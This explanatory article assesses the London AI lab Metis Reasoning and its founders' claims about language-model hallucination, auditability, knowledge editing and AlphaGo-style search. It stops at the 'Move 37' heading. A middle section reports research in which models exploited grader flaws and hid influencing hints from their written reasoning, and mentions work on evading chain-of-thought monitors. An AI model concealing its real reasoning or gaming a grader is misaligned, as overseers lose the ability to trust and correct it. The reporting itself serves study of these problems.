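# Metis Reasoning, Thore Graepel's London AI lab: what it claims and how to judge it

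## What Metis Reasoning has announced and who founded it

Metis Reasoning is an artificial intelligence company in London. Thore Graepel, a machine learning researcher who helped build the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, unveiled it in October 2026 with three co-founders. The founders argue that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, cannot be trusted to reason, and that making them bigger will not fix this. They want to build systems that keep an explicit, readable record of their knowledge, how certain it is and what evidence supports it. They say they have a working prototype, but they had published no test results by early December 2026.

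Late on 19 October, Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, reported an interview with Graepel. The company released a white paper, "The Age of Reasoning", alongside the launch, and Constantin (2026), in *Ex-DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel launches London AI lab Metis Reasoning*, summarised it on 20 October. Reporters emphasised different selling points. Butcher's headline was about hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs present as fact, while Constantin led with trust. Tech.eu's *Former Google DeepMind top researcher launches London “compute-efficient” AI company* (2026) put compute efficiency in its headline and robotics and engineering just below it. These are separate claims, and good evidence for one would do little to support the others.

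Butcher reports that Metis will work from King's Cross, the part of London where Google DeepMind also has its headquarters, and that Graepel is understood to be raising a large round of venture capital. According to Constantin, the white paper lists further offices in Singapore and Los Angeles. Constantin also cites Tech.eu for a headcount of 12. The lab is easily confused with another Metis, a decision-making model that the Dutch company GreenPT released the same month and that IO+ covered in *Dutch AI model Metis takes on US giants in automated decisions* (2026).

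### The terms of the argument

An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The technology news site UKTN (2025) compares it to a very powerful predictive text program. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a probability of 95 percent to "Canberra" and 3 percent to "Sydney", and spread the rest over thousands of other continuations. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next word.

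The model's weights are the numbers that produce those probabilities. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes weights as the strength of the connections between a network's "neurons", and a large model can have billions or even trillions of them. Training adjusts them to improve the predictions. The weights hold whatever the model has learned about Australia, but they contain no separate entry for Canberra that a user can look up, check and correct.

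If the software picks "Sydney", the result is a hallucination, and it reads as smoothly as the right answer would. Highfield calls hallucinations and confident nonsense "par for the course" for anyone who uses AI. In the interview with Butcher, Graepel says this happens because today's models predict text and do not establish verifiable facts.

The industry's usual remedy is scaling, which means improving a model by using more computing power, data or parameters (roughly, the model's weights), either in training or when the model answers. Users can often see some of the extra work at answer time as a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. People once had to ask for this with prompts such as "let's think step by step". Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have trained most new models to do it without being asked, and scores in mathematics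 and programming have risen quickly as a result.

Graepel told Butcher that Metis uses neural networks to interpret language and images, and combines them with explicit knowledge and structured reasoning. He accepts that this falls broadly under neuro-symbolic AI, the name for systems that combine neural networks with explicit facts, rules or search. Symbolic programs, the older tradition, apply rules to statements that a person can read, such as "warfarin thins the blood". Anyone can check what such a program did, but somebody has to supply the statements, and the rules tend to fail when the world is messier than their author expected. Neural networks handle messy situations far better but are far harder to check.

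A small experiment suggests why researchers keep trying to combine neural networks with other methods. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) tested AlexNot, a program they built without a neural network, on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each, and a person can read all of its reasoning. They then combined it with the previous year's top neural entry. The pair scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger present as better than either alone.

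The two percentages come from different sets of tasks, so subtracting one from the other does not give the size of the gain. Large commercial LLMs, which are not bound by the contest's hardware limits, score far higher. The experiment also pooled the answers of two programs, a much looser combination than Metis's plan to have neural and symbolic parts work through a single problem together. The result supports the general idea that the two kinds of system can make up for each other's gaps, but it is not evidence about Metis's own design.

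### What the founders object to, and what they propose

According to Constantin's summary, the founders criticize LLMs because the models hallucinate, nobody can audit their reasoning, and users cannot inspect the knowledge behind an answer because it is stored in the weights. The founders argue that chains of thought do not solve these problems because the written steps often do not reflect how the model reached its answer. Graepel blames the transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly every LLM. He told Butcher that its "original sin" is storing knowledge of the world in the weights together with the process that reasons about it.

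The founders make this complaint much more strongly in some places than in others. In the white paper they write of "a significant set of problems that no amount of scaling can solve", which still leaves many uses for LLMs. Graepel told Butcher more specifically that more scaling will never provide "an auditable reasoning trace that you can actually trust". His co-founder Piers Ingram went further, telling Tech.eu in a remark Constantin quotes that in engineering, science, medicine and law, "the arguments that the models come up with basically can't be trusted."

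A long run of sound arguments from an ordinary LLM would be strong evidence against Ingram's version of the claim but not against Graepel's, because a model can be right every time and still give no dependable account of how it reached its answers. Graepel says LLMs lack an audit trail, a record of the facts and steps that actually produced an answer. A hospital or a court may need one even from a system that rarely makes mistakes, while a programmer who can run the code to see whether it works may not care.

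Metis proposes to separate knowledge from reasoning. A knowledge record would explicitly store what the system knows, how certain it is and on what evidence. A second component, the judgment system, would check each new claim and reject any that lacks support, Constantin reports, and the system would always take the next step it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. The founders draw inspiration from AlphaGo, especially Move 37, a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder. "You can think of Metis Reasoning as a generalisation of AlphaGo," Graepel told Butcher.

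Several of the company's other promises follow from that separation. If the knowledge is explicit, Graepel argues, developers can inspect it, edit it and control who has access to it. If a regulator lowered the maximum dose of a drug, for example, an engineer could in principle change one entry, and every later answer that depends on it would change too. Developers could also work on the reasoning process separately. Graepel extends the argument to AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. When an agent does something unwanted, he says, investigators can examine only its chain of thought, which does not fully reveal why it acted. He thinks explicit knowledge would also make safeguards more reliable. The company also claims that storing and reusing verified knowledge would take less computing than generating each answer afresh.

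All of this is inferred from a design. It holds only if the answers are actually based on the record and the record's entries are true.

### The four founders

Graepel became known for his work at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, much of which concerned prediction under uncertainty. His best-known result there is TrueSkill, a rating system that he, Ralf Herbrich and Tom Minka built to match players on Xbox Live. The Elo system used in chess gives each player a single number, while TrueSkill stores both an estimate of the player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A newcomer starts at 25 with an uncertainty (a standard deviation) of about 8.3. If one newcomer beats another in a game without draws, the winner's estimate rises to about 29.2, the loser's falls to about 20.8, and the uncertainty for both shrinks to about 7.2. After many games the uncertainty is small, so one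 surprising result barely moves the estimate.

That is close to what Metis now wants to do for facts in general. Graepel and other Microsoft colleagues also used the idea to predict which advertisements people would click on the Bing search engine, in a system that kept an uncertainty for each of its weights. An LLM normally has one value per weight and no margin of error. Highfield reports on one attempt to fill this gap, a method from Peter Coveney of University College London (UCL) and Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, that estimates how uncertainty in a trained neural network's weights affects some of its predictions. Nobody has yet shown that the method can detect hallucinations in a chatbot.

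Graepel has built systems that track their own uncertainty, and they worked at the scale of Xbox and Bing. Games and advertisements suit such systems because the result arrives quickly and nobody disputes who won or whether a person clicked. A claim in medicine or law may take years to settle, and the evidence along the way may conflict. TrueSkill is a good reason to think Graepel understands the mathematics of updating an estimate, but a weaker reason to think the same methods will work on open-ended questions.

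Graepel was already working on Go at Microsoft. In 2006 he, Herbrich and David Stern published a system that predicted expert players' moves from patterns on the board, roughly what one of AlphaGo's neural networks later did. He then joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and co-wrote the 2016 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo with 19 others. Reporters call him AlphaGo's co-creator, which is fair as long as it's clear that he shared the work. David Silver led the team, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*.

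Graepel moved from DeepMind to Altos Labs, a biotechnology company that studies how to rejuvenate cells, and later returned to Google DeepMind. He left again in the summer of 2026. Butcher notes that Graepel is also Chair of Machine Learning at UCL.

Constantin briefly describes the other three. Ingram is a technology and biotech entrepreneur who has raised more than $350m over his career, a figure that does not represent Metis's funding. Michael Warren is a robotics expert who worked at Boeing. David Berman is head of AI at the technology consultancy Cambridge Consultants and advises the UK government and NATO on AI. Constantin describes Berman's consultancy job in the present tense, so an investor might ask how much time he gives Metis.

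Ingram knows biotechnology, where the first testers came from, and Warren knows robotics, which Graepel names as a priority. Their backgrounds make it more likely that Metis will find people willing to try the product, but don't show how well it works.

### What exists so far

Graepel told Butcher that Metis has "a prototype that can reason about PhD-level scientific problems", and that scientists connected to the founders' biotechnology ventures have tested it. These scientists may well be good judges of answers in their own fields, but their ties to the founders mean they are not independent judges of the company. Without their results, outsiders can't tell whether they worked through a long list of problems with known answers or spent an afternoon trying things out.

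"PhD-level" does not distinguish the prototype from current LLMs either. In 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 had outscored experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LLMs have improved a great deal since. To show an advantage, Metis would have to give its system and a current LLM the same problems and compare how often each is wrong, how well each one's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether each one's explanation reflects how it reached its answer.

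Butcher reports that the company had not yet published independent benchmarks demonstrating its claimed advantages. This was the largest gap at the launch, and it remained in early December 2026, less than two months later, though Graepel had promised nothing that soon. He expects an "industry-hardened" system to be ready for external testing within three to six months, which means between late January and late April 2027. This is the first timetable outsiders can hold the company to. External testing won't necessarily lead to published results, so customers who take part would do well to agree beforehand on who may release them.

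Until then, the company's case rests mostly on argument. Its main claims follow, with the evidence it had offered for each by early December 2026.

| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| LLMs hallucinate, and users can neither audit their reasoning nor inspect their knowledge | Argument in the white paper, as Constantin summarises it |
| No amount of scaling can solve a significant set of problems | Argument in the white paper; no published test in which a scaled-up LLM fails and Metis's system succeeds |
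| AlphaGo's principles extend to science, medicine and robotics | AlphaGo's victory at Go in 2016; no published results from Metis in the other fields |
| Developers can inspect, edit and control access to what the system knows | Graepel's description of the design to Butcher; external testing still to come |
| The prototype can reason about PhD-level scientific problems | Graepel's word, and trials by scientists with ties to the founders' ventures; no scores |
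| Reusing verified knowledge lowers computing costs | An argument from the design; no cost figures |
| Explicit knowledge makes AI agents safer and their safeguards more reliable | An argument from the design; no safety tests |
| The approach suits robots, because "robotics is a reasoning problem" | Graepel's statement and Warren's background; no results from a robot |
| Systems of this kind could eventually replace all existing AI | Graepel's stated belief |

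## Checking the three faults Metis finds in language models

The white paper names three faults in language models: hallucination, reasoning that nobody can audit, and knowledge that users cannot inspect. All three are real in late 2026, but scaling affects them differently. Developers have sharply cut hallucination in some models without abandoning LLMs. Larger models, however, seem able to leave more of their reasoning unwritten, and nobody can yet list what a model's weights contain.

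### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace hallucination to both stages of a model's training. They argue that pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, produces false statements even when every document is accurate. Post-training turns the model into an assistant and often aims to make it more truthful, but they argue that the industry's tests give developers little reason to remove the false statements.

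The argument starts with judging whether a given statement is valid, which is easier than writing a valid one. Any language model can do this crudely, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and those above some cut-off can be counted as valid and the rest as errors. A model that wrote only true statements, in roughly the proportions found in its training data, would also judge well. So if the data offer no way to tell true statements from false ones, the model will write false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in judging.

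If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, one date is right, 364 are wrong, and a model with nothing to go on gives each a probability of 1/365. The cut-off in the proof is one divided by the number of wrong answers, here 1/364, which is slightly higher, so the model rejects every date. Half the statements in the judging test are true and half are false, so rejecting them all gives an error rate of 50 percent. The minimum error rate for writing is twice that, minus a small correction of 1/364, which comes to 99.7 percent, the same as for a random guess at a birthday.

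The same inequality also covers many other kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues stress that it doesn't depend on next-word prediction or the transformer, both of which Graepel blames. A different architecture that learned from the same documents would have the same gaps in its knowledge and would need some way to avoid filling them with guesses.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how large those gaps are. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears often, but some people's birthdays appear only in a single obituary. Suppose a collection contains 100 million mentions of birthdays, and a fifth of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About a fifth of further mentions from the same sources would then concern people whose birthdays aren't in the collection, according to a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The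 model can only guess those birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday questions. Their exact theorem allows for chance, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 18 percent in this example.

A bigger network trained on the same documents would have the same minimum. More documents would help with some facts, but they would also add others that appear only once.

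Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the question. Kalai and colleagues asked the LLM DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. LLMs process text in chunks that often span several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, one. Extra computing at answer time fixed this error, but it could not have supplied a missing birthday, although a web search might.

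The theory defines truth narrowly. According to *Innovation* (2026), a fact in the earlier framework of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala is a statement that the source of the documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version avoids this oddity by assuming that all training data are correct. Real documents contain mistakes, and models repeat them, so actual error rates may be higher than the theory's minimum. Metis would have the same problem if it filled its knowledge record from the same documents.

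### Tests that reward guessing

A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for that answer. On such a test, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer, so developers who choose models by their scores end up choosing models that guess.

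To fix this, the team proposes penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining to answer scores zero, then a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. Its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points at 60 percent confidence and 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points at 90 percent.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to reduce wrong answers on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, the share of questions they answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 percent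 of the questions, and its right answers from 71 to 61 percent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 percent, and its right answers from 49 to 42 percent.

The researchers also ran versions in which they told the models they would lose three or nine points for each error. Without the double check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

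Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. They point out that even a trivial system could avoid hallucinating if it answered from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says hallucination is avoidable. Accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can decline to answer those.

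If an LLM can learn to decline, stopping it from hallucinating doesn't require a new architecture. But Metis's proposal to keep knowledge in an explicit store still has some support. The trivial system that never hallucinates also uses one, and Kalai and colleagues write that a neural network recalls publication titles less reliably than a database. "It knows what it knows. It knows what it doesn't know," Graepel told Butcher about the Metis system. He is promising that it will decline when it should, and anyone can test that against LLMs that have learned to decline.

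### How often current models hallucinate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of hard factual questions that penalises wrong answers. A model's net score is in effect the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. The benchmark also gives a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering in part.

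When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The company later removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon led on this harder version at the start of November 2026, with a net score of 54. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives figures for Gemini 4 Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on the original version. The values marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

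| Model | Benchmark version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54% | about 40% | about 6% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

Google's newer model gets a slightly larger share of questions right than the older one, and a far smaller share wrong, even though the questions are harder. Most of the improvement comes from declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 recalls more than Gemini 4 Carbon but guesses much more often when it doesn't have the answer. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Claude, while Gemini would be safer for someone who acts on the answers without checking them. But in late October, Google was still offering Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis'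 *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

A highly capable model may still guess when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November, although Astra ranked second for factual knowledge. The rates are for hard questions that test a model's recall, so a product that can search the web should do better on many of them.

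Scoring rules have also started to change. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, which gives developers a reason to teach their models to decline to answer. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the ranking to fewer hallucinations. The model's hallucination rate of 4 percent was the lowest listed. This is roughly what Kalai and colleagues hoped would happen if a prominent leaderboard penalised guessing.

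Models also still make mistakes on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly on every attempt. The top model scored 92.4 percent. The standard is strict, because a model that answers a question correctly 99.9 percent of the time has only about a 90 percent chance of getting through a hundred attempts without a mistake. It is also the standard that matters to a company that will ask a model the same question thousands of times a day.

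So the founders are right that LLMs still hallucinate, and probably right that scaling alone will not stop it. Butcher reports a stronger claim from the white paper, that solving the problem takes a different architecture, but the Gemini figures count against that. An LLM that gives a wrong answer to about 5 percent of very hard questions is a much tougher competitor for Metis than the models of a year earlier.

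### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. The best-known test of this comes from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Another put the answer in hidden data accompanying the question, and others suggested that the model had obtained the answer improperly.

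The researchers then looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. The hint had almost certainly influenced those answers, and the researchers allowed for the few changes that would have happened by chance. A faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. For hints that involved improper access or a way to cheat the grader, the figures were 20 and 29 percent.

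The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. They often contained elaborate arguments for the hinted answer. Faithfulness was also 44 percent lower for Claude and 32 percent lower for DeepSeek-R1 on the harder of the two question sets. That is unwelcome because people most need a model's reasoning when they can't easily check its answer.

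Chen and colleagues also tried further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers. The model's chains of thought became more faithful at first, but faithfulness then levelled off at 28 percent on the easier questions and 20 percent on the harder ones. In another experiment, they trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let the models earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of the six settings, fewer than 2 percent of their chains of thought mentioned it.

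A model's explanation of its method can differ from the method it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. The researchers then asked the model how it had done the sum. Its answer was to add 6 and 9 and carry the one, as children learn at school, which is a correct method but not the method it had used.

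A good objection to the hint experiments is that a model can take a hint without any working, so it has no need to write about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hidden task hard enough that models had to work through it in writing. The models then revealed much more and had trouble hiding what they were doing. So a chain of thought may leave out an influence that needs no working and still be a fairly good guide to a long calculation.

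That is less reassuring the more a model can work out without writing anything, and this ability seems to grow with scale. Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that it closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

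Metis has its strongest case on this fault. Graepel's claim that scaling will "never" give a trustworthy trace is still a prediction, since someone may find a training method that keeps written reasoning true to how the model reached its answer. But scaling as practised so far has not produced a trustworthy trace, and Wang and colleagues' result suggests that scaling makes the task harder. A neatly laid out record from Metis's system would not be enough either, since the system would have to pass the same kind of hint test.

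### What researchers can read in the weights

Specialists can now inspect some of the knowledge behind a model's answer, but users still cannot. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, has made real progress since 2025, mostly by studying activations, the temporary numbers a model computes from its weights as it processes a text.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity that represented Texas and promoted the answer "Austin". To check this interpretation, they replaced the Texas activity with activity that represented California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model has a default tendency to decline questions about people, which familiar names suppress. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, this tendency can be wrongly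 suppressed, and the model can hallucinate an answer.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) explained a different skill of the same model in more detail. When a text has lines of a fixed width, the model has to predict where each line will break, so it needs to count the characters in the line so far. The researchers found this count laid out along a curve in the activations, like marks on a bent ruler. Other parts of the network aligned this curve with a second one for the line's width, which showed how much room was left for the next word.

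The researchers confirmed these detailed findings by changing the activations and seeing the output change as predicted. But explaining one sentence or one skill took a great deal of expert work. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. No existing method can list everything a model has stored about warfarin, with its certainty about each item and the item's sources. Scaling does not help here either, because a larger model gives researchers more to decode.

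### Why editing one fact is difficult

Correcting a fact in a language model is a different task from reading it. In a simplified picture, a layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers that stands for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, by a large grid of weights. The result is another list, which stands for what the model associates with that subject. Researchers call the first list a key and the second a value. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an engineer changes the grid so that the tower's key produces "Rome" instead of "Paris".

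But the same grid is also used for every other subject. Suppose all keys have the same length, and another landmark's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's by 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the keys are identical. The simplest possible edit will then shift the other landmark's value by a fifth as much as it shifts the tower's. The edit leaves another subject's value unchanged only if the two keys don't overlap at all. If each key has 4,000 numbers, at most 4,000 keys can avoid overlapping with one another, and a large model has to hold far more facts than that.

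In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, which reduces the damage by steering the change away from the other keys the layer usually handles. It works well for a single edit. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made many edits in a row to one model. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits and some of its other abilities, and then a single further edit could make it collapse.

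An edit may also change too little. If an engineer edits a model to name a new British prime minister, its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change as well. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested such questions in *MQuAKE*. The edited models could usually repeat the new fact, but did very badly on questions that depended on it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) found similar failures in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. A model may have learned a fact's consequences separately from the fact itself, in which case editing the fact leaves them unchanged.

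Even for simple edits, the reported success rates were too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that methods with a reported success rate of about 97 percent succeeded only 38.5 percent of the time under realistic conditions. Earlier tests had given the model parts of the correct answer while it was answering.

The fault is therefore real for a drug company that must change a maximum dose everywhere at once. A common workaround is to leave the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, which gave Cohen and colleagues their best results. Many commercial products do much the same by looking up current documents and giving them to the LLM with the question. The documents are explicit, and staff can edit them and control who sees them. But such a product can't guarantee that the model will use the document rather than the older figure in its weights.

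Metis would need to guarantee this. It plans to use neural networks to interpret language and images, and the weights in those networks will be no easier to read than anyone else's. Its advantage would have to come from making every answer depend on the record.

### Whether LLMs can reason at all

Some critics go further than Graepel and argue that LLMs only appear to reason. Their best-known evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models puzzles and made them steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

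On easy puzzles, models that wrote out their reasoning did no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes did worse. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning helped. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds failed completely. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not improve their results. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

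Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were partly at fault. The larger versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, and the researchers marked the models wrong for failing to find one. Some of the Hanoi solutions were also too long for the models to write out. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens (the chunks of text that models produce) per move, that is more than 160,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models wrote it correctly.

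Lack of space can't explain every failure, because the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the 1,023 moves would have fitted easily. Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models still had trouble at about eight disks even when they could work in stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of people once the researchers included only solvable versions. The original study found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures by hand, but it didn't show that LLMs are unable to reason.

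Later results make the broader charge very hard to defend. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

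Mathematicians have even stronger evidence, because a proof checker such as Lean can test every step of an argument. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, an article that also covers a dispute over credit for the method. In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a central open problem in optimization. It passed Lean too, as Huiberts (2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

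There are examples from engineering too, one of the fields in which Piers Ingram distrusts models' arguments. Anthropic (2026) reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. An engineer can rely on those proofs without trusting Claude, because the checker has tested them. Graepel could fairly point out that the checker is a symbolic program, and that Claude and the checker together are closer to his approach than to an LLM working alone.

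Such successes have not settled how far scaling can go. The AI news site Transformer reported in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It also quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The white paper's set of problems that scaling can't solve certainly exists if it includes questions that nobody has the information to answer, but Metis's system couldn't answer those either. The company needs problems that its system can solve and a larger LLM can't, and that set has shrunk quickly in mathematics and physics.

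### A right answer and a real reason

The two results don't contradict each other, because TheoPhysEval measured whether the answers were right, while Chen and colleagues measured whether the stated reasons were the real ones. A model could score 49 out of 50 on the first test and still not mention three out of four hints it used on the second.

A checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, even if the model reached the conclusion by a lucky guess and built the argument afterwards. The proof doesn't show what went on inside the model, but mathematicians don't need that to learn from it whether the theorem is true and why.

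Medicine and law rarely offer such a check, so people there rely more on the reasons a model gives. A hospital might use an LLM to suggest diagnoses. Suppose a referring doctor's letter names a suspected disease, and the model suggests the same disease but cites only the blood results in its written reasoning. If referring doctors are usually right, the model will score well on accuracy. But the letter may have determined the answer without appearing in the reasoning, as the Stanford professor's opinion often did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. When the referring doctor is wrong, the model may repeat the mistake and justify it with the blood results, and the specialist who reads that explanation will take it for an independent second opinion.

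## Checking what AlphaGo's success shows

The faults of LLMs alone do not justify Metis's design. The founders rely on AlphaGo to make that case, and Constantin reports that the white paper opens with the program's most famous move. AlphaGo does show that a neural network can play far better when a program uses it to explore possible future moves than when it has to choose a move immediately. But later networks learned to play very well without a separate search, and Go has features that helped AlphaGo and that medicine and law lack.

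### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves. That allows roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences of play, far too many for any computer to check. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo searches only a tiny fraction of them. It uses one neural network to pick out moves worth examining and another to evaluate a position without playing on to the end.

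The first of these, the policy network, gives each possible move a probability. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. It predicted the player's next move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then trained by playing against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning, and eventually beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.

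The value network estimates who will win from a given position, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). When the team first trained it on human games, it memorised how each game ended instead of learning to judge positions. So the team had the stronger copy of the policy network play about 30 million new games against itself, and took one position from each.

AlphaGo uses its networks in a tree search to choose moves. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of moves to the edge of what the search has explored. The value network evaluates the position there, and a fast, crude move-picker also plays the game out from it to a win or loss. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses them to update the value of every move along the line. When its time is up, it plays the move that the simulations visited most often.

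At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, n is the number of visits to that move, and N is the number of visits to all the moves from the same position. The constant c sets how adventurous the search is, and it was 5 when AlphaGo played the European champion Fan Hui. Everything after Q is a bonus, which is larger for moves the policy network favours and shrinks as the search visits them. Suppose the search has made 100 visits, all to three moves:

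| Move | P | Visits (n) | Value (Q) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 79 | 0.20 | 5 × 0.50 × 10 / 80 = 0.31 | 0.51 |
| B | 20% | 19 | 0.15 | 5 × 0.20 × 10 / 20 = 0.50 | 0.65 |
| C | 3% | 2 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.03 × 10 / 3 = 0.50 | 0.60 |

B gets the next visit because the search has tried it less, even though the policy network gives A the highest probability and A has the best results so far. If the values don't change, B also gets the two visits after that, and then C has the highest score. The search soon stops choosing a move that gives poor results, but it keeps choosing one that does better than expected.

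### Move 37

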